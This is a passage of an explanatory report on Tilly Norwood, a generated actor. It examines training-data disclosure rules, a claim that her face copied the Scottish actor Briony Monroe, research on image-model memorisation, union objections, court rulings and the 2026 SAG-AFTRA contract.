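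Even a complete summary would leave a lot out. Under the Commission's template, a large company is asked to name the top 10% of the internet domains it copied material from, by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. From an entry for youtube.com, an actor could learn that the company had used YouTube, but not whether it had used a scene with her in it.

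California has a similar law that covers older systems. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers to post a general description of their training data for any generative system released since 2022 and offered to Californians. They have to state whether the data includes copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed any of it. The law covers tools of the generation used in the sketch, but it doesn't require a list of works either.

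Neither law is likely to require much of Particle6. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training a LoRA of Norwood would take a tiny fraction of that.

The studio could still make the vendors' summaries more useful by naming its tools and their versions, because anyone could then look up what each vendor has published. On the promotional website Tilly Norwood, the character calls for "real rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure". Particle6 gave Broadcast a list of software for a two-minute sketch, but IBM notes that the studio has not named the tools for *Misaligned*.

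### "Stolen furniture from culture"

On the second day of interviews in London, Brodesser-Akner asked Norwood whether she had any training as an actor. Norwood replied that she was built from language, performance patterns, scripts, interviews and voice work, "all that lovely stolen furniture from culture". The blogger who reprinted the interview wrote that Norwood "admits that it's 'stolen'".

The language model behind Norwood cannot testify about its own training the way a witness can testify about a theft. Training set the model's weights without recording which documents contributed to which weight, or who owned the documents. When somebody asks about its training, the model generates a likely reply, as it does for any other question.

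That reply can draw on three things. The training data contains thousands of articles about how AI models are trained, many of which call it theft. The developer also trains its chatbot to describe itself in certain ways, and the studio's prompt asks for a witty character who jokes at her own expense. "Stolen furniture" sounds like a combination of the articles and the prompt, neither of which involves inspecting the training data.

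Bayes' rule makes the point more exactly:

odds after the remark = odds before × P(remark | unlicensed data) / P(remark | licensed data)

If OpenAI had licensed every word it trained on, the training data would still have included the articles about stolen data, and the studio's prompt would have been the same. If Norwood would make such a remark in 5% of interviews whether or not the data were licensed, the fraction is 0.05/0.05, or 1, and hearing the remark should not change anyone's opinion about the data.

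The day before, Brodesser-Akner had asked whether Norwood drew on what she had "read or absorbed" when she acted. Norwood said that she used "patterns, memory, rhythm, intention" and then made choices. She did not mention theft. Particle6 adjusted her prompts overnight, and she gave a different account of the training data in the second interview, although the history of that data can't have changed.

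ChatGPT generated the remark, which also covers other companies' models. Any "voice work" behind Norwood's speech would be in ElevenLabs' training data, and the performances behind her acted scenes would be in Google's or ByteDance's. ChatGPT has no more access to that data than the public does.

Particle6 could have written a statement about the data into the prompt. Norwood's remark would then reflect what the studio believed, and Van der Velden has said that she doesn't know whether the vendors paid. People at the company were certainly familiar with the idea. During Brodesser-Akner's visit, a team of comedy writers was starting to develop a film about Norwood and the hatred directed at her. According to the synopsis of *Misaligned* that IBM quotes, Tilly becomes ashamed that "her very being has been built on the whole of humanity". The remark may therefore show something about how the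 studio wants her to talk.

Norwood's list is partly accurate, since language models do learn from scripts and interviews. The evidence for this comes from court records, the companies' admissions and reporting on the vendors, and her statement adds nothing to it. A model's output can sometimes be evidence about its training, when it reproduces a passage or picture closely enough that anyone can check it against the original.

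## Is she a composite of real actors?

Whoopi Goldberg complained that Norwood was "generated with 5,000 other actors" and had Bette Davis's attitude and Humphrey Bogart's lips, Jane Bradley reported. People who call Norwood a composite can mean any of three things, each of which would leave different evidence.

- **Her face copies one person's.** The evidence would be a photograph that one of her pictures reproduces in detail, or a studio file showing that somebody uploaded that person's picture or typed her name.
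- **Her face blends a few identifiable people.** The evidence would be prompts or reference images of those people, or a test that placed her face much closer to them than to other women of the same age and colouring.
- **Her face follows statistical patterns that a model learned from a very large number of people.** The evidence would be the vendor's training records, and experiments showing that models can draw faces that don't depend on any one photograph.

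Tilly Norwood is almost certainly a composite in the statistical sense, because all image models learn this way. The dispute is about whether she is also a composite in one of the other two senses.

### Briony Monroe

Monroe, a Scottish actor who was 28 at the time, heard about Norwood from a colleague who had seen a promotional picture. In her first public statement, she said that "an image of my face may have been used for this picture", according to The New Daily's *Meet AI actress Tilly Norwood* (2025). The medieval-themed picture appeared on Norwood's Instagram page. Monroe said she had to sit down when she saw it, according to STV News' *I believe my face was used to create an AI actress* (November 2025). She also recognised her own mannerisms in a scene from Norwood's showreel.

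Monroe believes that one picture of Norwood copies her and that the character as a whole is a blend. She told The Scotsman that the other pictures don't look like her, that Norwood "just changes completely" between scenes, and that the studio will have used many actresses' faces. Social media users also noticed the likeness to Monroe, but some saw a likeness to the actress Florence Pugh as well.

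Xicoia denied it. A spokesperson said that Monroe's likeness, image, voice and personal data "have not been used in any way", and that the company developed Norwood from scratch. Particle6 calls the resemblance a coincidence. Equity, the British performers' union, approached the producer on Monroe's behalf and later sought legal advice. The STV report appears to be the latest news of the case, and no lawsuit, settlement or independent comparison of the pictures seems to have followed.

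If Particle6 had based the character on Monroe, most of Norwood's pictures should look like Monroe, because the studio tries to keep Norwood's face the same from picture to picture. Monroe's own account therefore counts against that possibility. The medieval picture could still have had a separate origin if the studio redrew a photograph of someone else as Norwood, much as it adjusted pictures for the *Times Magazine*, and some of the original person's features might have survived. Nothing suggests that the studio did this with a photograph of Monroe, and its denial rules it out, but the production files for that picture would settle the question.

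### What the studio can and can't know

Particle6 can truthfully say that it never uploaded Monroe's picture or typed her name. But it doesn't know what the vendors trained their tools on, so it can't rule out that her headshot was among the hundreds of millions of pictures used to train the model. Actors' headshots are all over the web, often with a name attached, so hers may well have been included.

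The studio therefore cannot support the claim "not in any way" if it covers the training of other companies' models. Van der Velden was more careful in Lisbon, where she said it was "not necessarily true" that Norwood was based on people's likeness, The Ankler reported. She added that her team avoids mentioning copyrighted material in its prompts.

Dominic Lees, who studies the on-screen use of AI at the University of Reading, calls the training data a "black box" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood stirs outrage in Hollywood*. He says that even the developer doesn't know where a model's output comes from, and that studios using AI therefore face a higher legal risk from people who claim their likeness was used. He is right about ordinary outputs, since nobody can trace a facial feature back through billions of weights to its source. But a developer that keeps its training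 pictures can search them for a near-copy of an output, and outside researchers have done so with models whose data is public.

Even if a photo was in the training data, it may not have affected the result. Monroe's headshot mattered only if the model would have drawn a different face without it. Experiments on small models give some idea of whether it would have.

### Forty lookalikes

Suppose one young woman in 100,000 looks strikingly like a given generated face, though nobody has measured the true rate. The UK has roughly four million women in their twenties, so about 40 of them could see Norwood's picture and be as shocked as Monroe was, even if the studio had copied nobody.

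Actors are more likely than most people to hear about such a resemblance, because their colleagues look at faces as part of their work. If 10,000 of the four million women are actors, the expected number of lookalikes among them for a single face is 0.1, which gives about a 10% chance of at least one. If Norwood's published pictures vary enough to count as 20 different faces, the expected number rises to 2 and the chance to about 86% (1 − e⁻²). Monroe remarked that Norwood keeps changing, which would make a coincidence more likely.

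By the same numbers, a woman's resemblance to Norwood is weak evidence that she was copied. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Particle6 had copied some woman in this population. If it had, she would look like Norwood, and so would about 40 others by coincidence. The chance that any particular lookalike was the source would be about 0.1 × 1/41, or 0.24%.

The mannerisms are probably not independent evidence for Monroe's case, because someone who has just seen her own face in a picture will be looking for herself in the clips. A match with one specific photograph, down to the lighting and the stray hairs, would be far less likely to happen by chance than a similarity in mannerisms.

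### When image models copy

Image models sometimes reproduce photographs they were trained on. In the classic demonstration, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to each other, they suspected that the model had memorised a picture and checked the results against the original.

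The researchers found 94 near-copies by a strict measure of pixel differences, and 109 when they included copies that people recognised by eye. The larger figure is about one for every 3,200 captions, and these were the captions most likely to produce copies. Of the copied pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, although the search favoured duplicated pictures. Google's first Imagen copied more often, producing 23 copies from its 1,000 most duplicated captions. It also reproduced three of the 500 unusual pictures that the researchers tried, and each of the three appeared only once in its training data.

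In one of their examples, Stable Diffusion was prompted for a photograph of Barack Obama and produced an unmistakable likeness that wasn't close to any single training picture. It had learned his face from many photographs. A model can therefore reproduce a person's likeness without copying a picture, at least if the person is famous and the prompt names him.

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces copying but doesn't prevent it. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) shows that newer systems, including Midjourney v4, can reproduce training pictures, and that systems trained on de-duplicated data can too. Many of the copies were what Webster calls template verbatims, which keep most of the original picture.

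More recently, researchers have studied how often copying happens and how to confirm it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on different numbers of pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, and generated 500 pictures with each model.

| Training pictures | Copies among 500 generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 |
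| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0 |

They also tested Stable Diffusion on 61 pictures that it was already suspected of memorising. They confirmed 36 with a test of typical copying, and 46 with one that also detects occasional copying. They warn mainly about the choice of comparison group, because when they compared each picture with random pictures, the test wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 that the model had not memorised. It is easy to make a similar mistake with Norwood, because almost any young woman with dark hair and freckles will look more like her than a random member of the public does.

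### Why they usually don't

In theory a diffusion model ought to copy. The denoising loss is lowest, on the training pictures, for a network that has memorised all of them. Given a noisy picture zₜ, such a network would estimate the clean picture as a weighted average of the training pictures z₁, z₂ and so on:

estimate = q₁z₁ + q₂z₂ + …, where qᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖zₜ − √aₜ · zᵢ‖² / 2(1 − aₜ))

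This is literally a composite at first, but it becomes a copy of one photograph as the noise falls. Suppose there are two training faces, and the squared distances in the formula are 10 and 12. When 1 − aₜ is 0.5, the nearer face gets 88% of the weight. When the noise has fallen and 1 − aₜ is 0.05, the nearer face gets practically all of it.

Real networks don't usually get that far, and Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*. They trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale pictures of celebrities' faces and checked during training how many generated faces were copies. They counted a face as a copy if its nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The models began to generate good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many pictures they were trained on. Copying began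 later, after roughly 300 steps per training picture, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 pictures and three million for 10,000.

In between, the network has learned what faces have in common but not yet the details of individual photographs, so a developer who stops training then gets new faces. Majhi and Bagchi's results fit this pattern. Their model trained on 1,000 pictures made 24 copies instead of 2 when they trained it three times as long.

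Bonnaire and colleagues used models with 1 to 16 million weights, while commercial ones have billions, and they mostly used a simpler training method than most developers do. Extending their rule to hundreds of millions of pictures would be a guess. The rule also describes the average picture, and Stable Diffusion's copies show that a photograph with a hundred duplicates in the training data is much more likely to be copied.

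In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues report the experiment that bears most directly on the composite claim. They split a collection of celebrity photographs into two sets with no picture in common, trained a model on each, and started both models from the same random noise. With up to 100 pictures per set, each model reproduced its own training pictures. With 100,000 per set, the two models generated nearly the same face, which didn't resemble any picture in either set.

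So a face can be independent of the particular photographs a model learned from. If replacing all 100,000 pictures barely changes the result, removing one headshot would presumably change it even less. But the collection, CelebA, has about 200,000 pictures of some 10,000 celebrities, so many of the same people probably appear in both sets. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the face didn't depend on particular people.

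### Matching generated faces to real people

Some face generators reproduce real people from their training photographs. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) studied six collections of artificial faces that researchers had made to train face-recognition software. They compared every artificial face with every photograph used to train its generator, then inspected the 1,500 closest pairs in each collection. In all six, they found faces that several observers agreed were real people from the training data, sometimes in a different pose or lighting.

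They also had to discard many pairs. Recognition software is unreliable for children, and some of the highest-scoring pairs were clearly different people or had no face in them. They concluded that similarity scores alone can't establish a leak.

*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores can be very misleading. It compared nine artificial face collections with real ones, using five recognition programs. At a setting that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 1,000, essentially every artificial face matched somebody in two large real collections, even when the generator had never seen those collections. The paper calls this phantom leakage. At the same setting, a search through four million women would produce about 4,000 false matches for Norwood. The programs also disagreed with each other. For one pair of collections, one program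 matched 0.3% of the faces and another matched 97.4%.

They instead ask whether artificial faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. They score this from 0 to 100, where 50 means the artificial faces are no closer. Three of the nine collections scored above 50 against real faces used to train their generators. CemiFace scored highest, at 93. It included copies of real photographs, but still scored 89 without them. The other six collections scored below 50.

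Borsukiewicz and colleagues also looked at the ten real photographs closest to each artificial face. These usually showed six to eight different people, and in most collections one person dominated the ten for fewer than 5% of the faces. This suggests that the faces are not usually simple copies of one person. The researchers conclude that most artificial faces draw on several identities, but a real woman's photograph would also have several near neighbours in a large collection, so having them does not show that a face is a blend.

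*FaceKit* (2026) describes a fair test of whether a face generator copies the people in its training pictures. The generator makes faces with rare genetic conditions and was trained for the test on 3,602 pictures of 2,547 patients. The researchers generated 4,785 faces and counted how many matched a training patient, then did the same with 957 real photographs of other patients with the same conditions. The generated faces matched no more often than the real ones did.

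Someone could test Monroe's claim in a similar way by comparing Norwood's pictures with photographs of Monroe and several thousand other women of the same age and colouring. If Monroe ranked low in similarity, that would be strong evidence against copying, but a high ranking would show little, because people first noticed her for her resemblance to Norwood. A full test is impossible without the vendor's training data, as Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out for closed models in general.

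### Mannerisms

Monroe's claim about the showreel needs different evidence, because a video model could copy a movement without copying a face. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) tests for memorised content and memorised motion separately. The content test compares single frames, and the motion test uses the changes from one frame to the next.

Research suggests that video models make exact copies of their training data less often than image models do. *VMDT* (2025) prompted video models with captions from their training data and compared the results with the original videos. The average similarity was about 0.24, against about 0.7 for image models. None of the video models reproduced a clip outright, though one left the letters "sh" from a Shutterstock watermark in its output. *VidLeaks* (2026) argues that video models tend to memorise striking frames or regions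 rather than whole sequences. If so, a model is relatively unlikely to memorise an actor's particular way of turning their head.

None of these studies tested whether a model can learn one person's gestures and reproduce them in another figure. Many people also share the same small head movements, and a video model learns the common ones best. Particle6 could have transferred a real performance to Norwood, but it says it adopted performance capture later.

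### What this means for a face made from generic prompts

The known copies mostly came from prompts that closely matched the caption of a training picture, often with a name in it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier methods of extracting pictures relied on such prompts or on access to the training data. Van der Velden's prompt described a pretty, smiling woman with dark hair, without naming anyone. But it reads rather like the caption of a stock photograph, and popular stock photographs have many duplicates, so it still carried some risk of producing a copy.

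Van der Velden's results are more reassuring than the prompt. Nasr and colleagues recognised a memorised picture because the model generated it repeatedly, whereas Van der Velden got a different woman each time and struggled to recreate the one she liked. This isn't how a model behaves when it has memorised a picture, although the prompts changed between attempts and an occasional copy could have appeared. Her team then altered the skin, hair and freckles, which would have made the face less like any original.

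The many early pictures that looked like Kim Kardashian suggest a limited kind of blending. Nobody reports that Van der Velden asked for Kardashian, but the model was presumably trained on an enormous number of pictures of her, which made its pretty, dark-haired women tend to resemble her. For the same reason, famous women probably influenced Norwood's face more than unknown ones. This makes Pugh a likelier influence than Monroe, whose photographs must be much rarer online. Goldberg's figure of 5,000 actors is probably far too low, and the model doesn't store lips separately, so it couldn't have picked out Bogart's.

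Any resemblance to a real person could also come from Van der Velden's own choices. She chose the face through hundreds of decisions and could have unknowingly steered it towards somebody she had once seen, which nobody could detect by examining a dataset.

On this evidence, Norwood's face is unlikely to be a copy of one person's. It very likely reflects patterns from an enormous number of people, with the most photographed having more influence.

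### Equity's data requests

In October 2025, The Guardian reported that Equity was threatening mass direct action over the use of actors' images in AI. Paul Fleming, its general secretary, planned to have members request their personal data from companies en masse. British law allows anyone to ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, and to receive a copy with an explanation of why the data is used and where it came from. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or up to three for complicated requests.

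A request to Particle6 should turn up any reference picture, prompt or training folder with Monroe's face or name in it. Deliberately concealing such material would be a criminal offence, so a negative reply would be stronger evidence than the statement to the press, though it would not cover the base models.

A request to a vendor is less promising. To answer it fully, the company would have to find one face among hundreds of millions of pictures, many without a name. Researchers at UCLA School of Law and other American universities made similar requests under California's privacy law, asking leading companies whether their personal information had been used to train generative AI. In 2024 they complained to the state's privacy regulator that the replies were inadequate. As the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* explains, companies such as OpenAI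 acknowledge in general terms that their training data includes personal details, but don't disclose which ones.

The number of requests would not strain the largest vendors either. OpenAI received 1,633,986 requests for access to data in 2024 and denied 534, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). It responded in less than 72 hours on average, which suggests that most requests were automatic exports of people's own accounts. If all of Equity's roughly 50,000 members wrote to OpenAI, they would add about 3% to that year's total. The same letters could overwhelm a studio of 30 people, because answering them at ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or between four and five years of one person's work.

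That pressure was part of the plan, since Fleming hoped it would push companies into collective agreements on AI. Equity doesn't appear to have published any replies or said how many members sent requests. Its next big step came in December 2025, when it asked film and television performers whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, and 99% of those who voted said yes.

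## Does the training story explain the backlash?

The training story explains only part of the backlash. The actors' unions made training a central complaint, but few of the actors who attacked Norwood in autumn 2025 mentioned it. Most of their objections would still apply if every vendor had licensed its data.

### SAG-AFTRA's argument

SAG-AFTRA issued its statement on 30 September 2025, a few days after Van der Velden presented Norwood in Zurich. As TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood* reported, the union began by opposing "the replacement of human performers by synthetics" and only then turned to training. It said that performers had given no permission and received no pay, and that the result was "using stolen performances to put actors out of work". Set out in steps, the argument is:

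1. The models behind Norwood learned from professional performers' work.
2. Nobody asked or paid those performers.
3. Norwood competes with them.
4. So making and using her wrongs them.

The first premise is very probably true of Veo 3, since Google trained it partly on YouTube videos. But those videos show ordinary people too. Van der Velden told Halliwell in a July 2026 Reuters interview that "we just have to accept that it's been trained on all of us". If so, actors are one of many groups with a claim.

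The union can reply that actors contributed as a group. A video model could do without any one actor's work, but it would probably be much worse at drama if it were trained without any professional acting. This is a better argument for paying actors collectively than individually, and each share might be small. If AI companies paid $50 million a year into a fund, an equal split among about 160,000 members would give each of them roughly $310. The phrase "stolen performances" is also too strong, because most of what a model learns is what many performances have in common.

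The second premise is true as far as anyone knows, but the companies may not have needed the actors' permission. An actor in an American film normally owns no copyright in it. The studio owns the film and has already paid the cast, so an AI company could license a studio's whole library without contacting any performers.

The union responds that actors sold a performance for a film and never agreed to help build a competitor. Hollywood already accepts that a new use can earn a new payment. After a strike in 1960, the studios agreed to pay actors residuals when new films were later shown on television. In *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy* (Pierrepont, 2026), Sean Astin, the union's president, argues that credit and compensation must follow the work. His moral claim is reasonable, but actors won residuals by bargaining, and copyright law alone wouldn't have provided them.

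### The comparison with a director

Van der Velden's best-known objection is that learning from other people's work doesn't require a licence. She told Broadcast that she doesn't question the directors she employs "on whether they've paid licenses for everything". She expects both directors and AI tools to deliver something original. She told RNZ that using AI is building "on top of the shoulders of giants".

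Her critics can answer that the cases differ in scale. *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, argues that time, experience and perspective limit what a human takes from others but don't limit AI. Its example is AlphaZero, Google's chess program, which learned from millions of games. The example is awkward because AlphaZero played those games against itself and took nothing from human players.

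The gap between how much video a person watches and how much a model is trained on may also be smaller than people imagine. Someone who watched two feature films a day for 40 years would see about 58,000 hours. The 100 million videos that Meta used to train Movie Gen would total about 278,000 hours if they averaged ten seconds each, nearly five times as much. The scale of use afterwards differs far more, because a director can make only a few films at once, while Google can rent the same trained model to millions of customers.

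The cases also differ in copying. A director watches a film, usually after somebody has paid for a ticket or subscription, while an AI developer copies the file and processes it. Copyright law restricts making copies. Models can also reproduce some of their training pictures. Directors sometimes plagiarise too, and Van der Velden says she strongly believes that nobody should plagiarise with AI.

The most damaging difference between Norwood and a human who learned from other humans is that Norwood could be a substitute for human actors. A newly trained director joins the same profession as the people she learned from, needs a salary and eventually retires. Van der Velden advertised how AI performers differ from humans when she launched Xicoia, promising "stars who never tire, never age", Comics Beat reported.

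Van der Velden has since weakened the comparison between a model and a director herself by agreeing that the companies should pay for training. If the two were alike in the relevant way, the model's developer would owe nothing.

Her other defence is that payment is a matter for the technology companies and the rights holders. The technology companies did do the copying, but that is a less convincing reason for a customer to do nothing, because studios can choose their suppliers. In July 2025, the AI company Moonvalley released a video model that it said it had trained only on licensed footage. Van der Velden told Halliwell that Particle6 bars staff from uploading copyrighted content without consent, but that rule doesn't affect what the vendor used to train its model.

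### Whether she competes with actors

The third premise was a prediction in 2025, and largely still is. Norwood isn't known to have taken a role from anyone. Van der Velden says Norwood belongs to a separate "AI genre", close to animation, and told Good Morning America in December 2025 that replacing actors was "absolutely not my plan". She also told Halliwell that people still paint even though photography exists.

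The union's own statement partly supports her. In it, the union says that audiences aren't interested in computer-generated content and that this content will put actors out of work. If nobody wants to watch synthetic actors, they are unlikely to replace stars, but a producer could still use a generated figure as the fourth customer in a café scene without anyone noticing.

The risk seems greatest in low-budget productions, advertising and short videos, where Pierrepont reports that synthetic actors could replace some background or supporting roles. In Michigan Public's *Could 'the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman' be an AI avatar?*, the producer Charlie Fink similarly expects "a ton of synthetic actors", though not in the best films. The same report cites a 2024 study that predicted generative AI would consolidate, replace or eliminate a little over 20% of American film, television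 and animation jobs by 2026. The study didn't look at actors separately, so we can't use it to estimate how many roles are at risk.

Photographers took most of the trade in miniature portraits within a few decades, although painting survived. Van der Velden's preferred alternative, in which actors license digital twins of themselves, could have a similar effect. She told The Ankler that an actor could appear in a commercial while filming two films. She expects the total amount of work to grow, but if it doesn't, two other actors would lose those jobs.

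Even if all three premises hold, competition alone doesn't wrong anyone, since actors regularly compete with people who learned from them. The union's conclusion depends on the combination of using performers' work, doing so without asking, and building a product that could reduce their pay. That is a serious complaint against the companies that trained the models. Applying it to Particle6 also requires assuming that a customer shares responsibility for how a supplier made its product, which many people accept for clothes and coffee.

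Van der Velden also points to her captured acting as proof that a human is behind Norwood. In a later statement that Brodesser-Akner quotes, the union accepted that there is "human effort" in assembling such characters but said the process "undermines the very ecosystem that makes storytelling possible". Van der Velden's acting doesn't answer that complaint, which is about other people's work.

### The law on training and likeness

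In one week of June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed over whether training a language model is like teaching schoolchildren to write. Both were applying fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup made that comparison and ruled that training on books was fair use. He didn't excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept in a library, and the company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works. Meta still won because the authors who sued hadn't produced enough evidence of harm to their market, but Chhabria wrote that such training would often be illegal.

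In September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of Westlaw's case summaries when it trained a rival legal search tool, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use is still an open question. None of the three cases involved film or acting. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros have sued AI companies, according to The Nightly's *‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood is at the centre of Hollywood*, but those studios are protecting films and characters they own.

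British law is no clearer on the central point. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the picture agency dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court rejected its claim that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, since the model's weights don't store the pictures, but the judge later allowed Getty to appeal that ruling. Britain's exception for computer analysis of copyrighted works covers only non-commercial research, so training a commercial model there without licences would carry considerable legal risk. A company that did the training abroad has a fairly strong defence for now.

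Copyright protects works such as films and photographs, but not an actor's face, and the copyright in a headshot usually belongs to the photographer. Many American states therefore have a separate right of publicity, which lets people object to commercial use of their identity. Yasmin Sobhanian, writing for Loyola Law School's entertainment law review, suggests that actors may be able to sue if their identifiable features appear in the training data. Such a case would be hard to win, because the right normally covers recognisable uses of a person, and people watching a film can't recognise a photograph in a dataset.

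British law gives people no general right over their own image. A celebrity can sue over a false suggestion of endorsement, but someone like Briony Monroe, who isn't famous, would have a better chance under data protection law. In the United States, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, was still calling on Congress in March 2026 to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people nationwide ownership of their voice and likeness (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*). The bill targets unauthorised replicas of particular people, so it wouldn't cover an original character who resembles nobody.

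Particle6 claims broad protection for Norwood. Aparna Watal reported in Lawyers Weekly that the venture's website describes her "imagery, videos, voice, personality, and likeness" as intellectual property that Particle6 manages. Actors would understandably resent a company claiming rights in an invented woman's likeness when they have so little control over how AI companies use their own.

### Was secrecy driving the backlash?

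Tom's Guide claims that the studio's lack of transparency about its dataset "is driving a massive industry backlash" and names Emily Blunt, Melissa Barrera and Natasha Lyonne. None of the three mentioned a dataset in the remarks that made news. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025) quotes Blunt pleading with agencies to "stop taking away our human connection". Barrera hoped that actors would leave any agent who signed Norwood. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Lyonne called for the guilds to boycott agencies that signed her.

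The timing doesn't fit either. In July 2025, Particle6 gave Broadcast a list of its software, and Hollywood paid little attention. The anger began in late September, when Van der Velden announced her talent studio and said that agencies were interested, a claim The Ankler's interviewer called "the thing that lit the fuse". Particle6 hadn't become more secretive in between. Broadcast had already mentioned talks with agencies in July, but in September the news reached many more actors and a signing sounded close.

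No agency is known to have signed her. Far Out's *Tilly Norwood creator claims AI actors are “more ethical” than humans* says that she secured representation, but TheWrap reports that agencies quickly turned her away, and Brodesser-Akner reports that they stopped calling.

Smith, Michigan Public and other reports quote eight actors who reacted in those first weeks: Blunt, Barrera, Lyonne, Chelsea Edmundson, Mara Wilson, Eiza González, Ariana DeBose and Whoopi Goldberg. Wilson, DeBose and Goldberg referred to the people or work that Norwood was made from. None of the eight complained that the studio was hiding its data. Journalists chose the quotations, so this is only a rough count, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim by Tom's Guide.

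Secrecy makes some complaints harder to settle. Shannon Sailing of Equity told BBC Radio that Norwood was an AI tool and that her union was concerned about where the performers' work used to make it had come from, Sobhanian reports. But disclosure would probably not calm the unions. If Google published a list of the films and interviews it had used, the list could confirm actors' suspicions that it trained on their work.

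### What would remain if every model were licensed

The objections made in September and October 2025 had at least five grounds. Licensing would directly address only the first.

| Ground | Example | With fully licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| Training without consent | DeBose said the technology mines human work "without consent or pay" | Mostly gone, if the performers had agreed as well as the studios |
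| Lost work | Wilson asked of the women whose faces she believed had gone into Norwood, "You couldn't hire any of them?" | Remains |
| Talent agencies' interest | Lyonne called for a boycott | Remains |
| Control over a young woman's image | Edmundson wasn't surprised that the first major AI actor was a young woman "they can fully control" | Remains |
| No human experience | SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion" | Remains |

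The actor Alexa Morden raised concerns about public money after people discovered that the British Film Institute had funded Particle6, and Van der Velden denied that the money had gone into Norwood, according to No Film School's *Tilly Norwood's Creator Denies BFI Funding Was Used to Develop the AI*. Licensing the training data would not address that complaint either.

Fear of lost work would be at least as strong with licensed models, because legal uncertainty is one reason studios are cautious. Brodesser-Akner thinks this fear is the real subject of the backlash, and writes that Van der Velden gave an industry's anxiety "a name to shout in despair". Northeastern University likewise described Hollywood's main worry as whether Norwood would doom acting.

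Edmundson's objection is about what the industry wants from actresses. Van der Velden can reply that nobody is harmed when a fictional character obeys, and she argued in a Variety essay that AI actors can be "more ethical" because real performers risk their bodies and mental health. But a performer who never refuses a scene could make it harder for a real actress to refuse one. *AI Commissioner* includes a joke about this, in which an executive says of Norwood, "She'll do anything I say." Van der Velden calls the line satire, but it also fairly describes what a generated performer offers a producer.

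The strength of the objection about experience depends on how the studio makes a scene. When Van der Velden acts it, a person with life experience supplies much of the performance. She told Halliwell that audiences have always empathised with animated characters. That is true, but animators and voice actors gave those characters their timing and feeling, so her comparison fits scenes captured from an actor better than scenes generated from prompts.

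The public has similar doubts. In a survey by the research firm NRG with TheWrap, 56% of respondents thought AI actors would never give a human-calibre performance. TheWrap didn't give the sample size. If there were 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the majority would be fairly secure. The question was about ability, so the result doesn't show what people think about training data or whether they would refuse to watch *Misaligned*.

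Many people in film still object to how AI is trained. Far Out reports that more than 700 industry figures, including Cate Blanchett and Scarlett Johansson, have signed a campaign that calls AI companies' use of their work theft. Lyonne's position also suggests that the source of the data can change how people judge a tool. She condemned Norwood while preparing to direct *Uncanny Valley*, a film that promises to use "ethical" AI, so she evidently objected to a synthetic actor seeking an agent rather than to all uses of AI.

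### The "Tilly tax" and the 2026 contract

SAG-AFTRA's proposals to the studios dealt mainly with jobs. Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* quotes a Variety report that the union was considering a royalty on synthetic actors before talks opened on 9 February 2026. Studios would pay the royalty into a union fund. The idea became known as the "Tilly tax", and Crabtree-Ireland said it was meant to ensure that "the economic incentives drive work for humans".

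Reports describe the fee in two ways. Swezey writes that it would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real one. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* describes the expected fee as the full amount the production would have paid a member for the role. Under the second version, a synthetic performer could still be cheaper, because productions also pay for things like a human actor's travel and insurance. Suppose an actor earns $1,200 for a day and has $500 in other costs, while a synthetic performer costs $300 to generate. With the fee, the synthetic performer would cost $1,500 and the actor $1,700.

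The studios refused the payment. Two studio sources told TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 2 May. Members approved it in June with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives its definition of a "Synthetic", which has to meet all of these conditions:

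- Generative AI created it.
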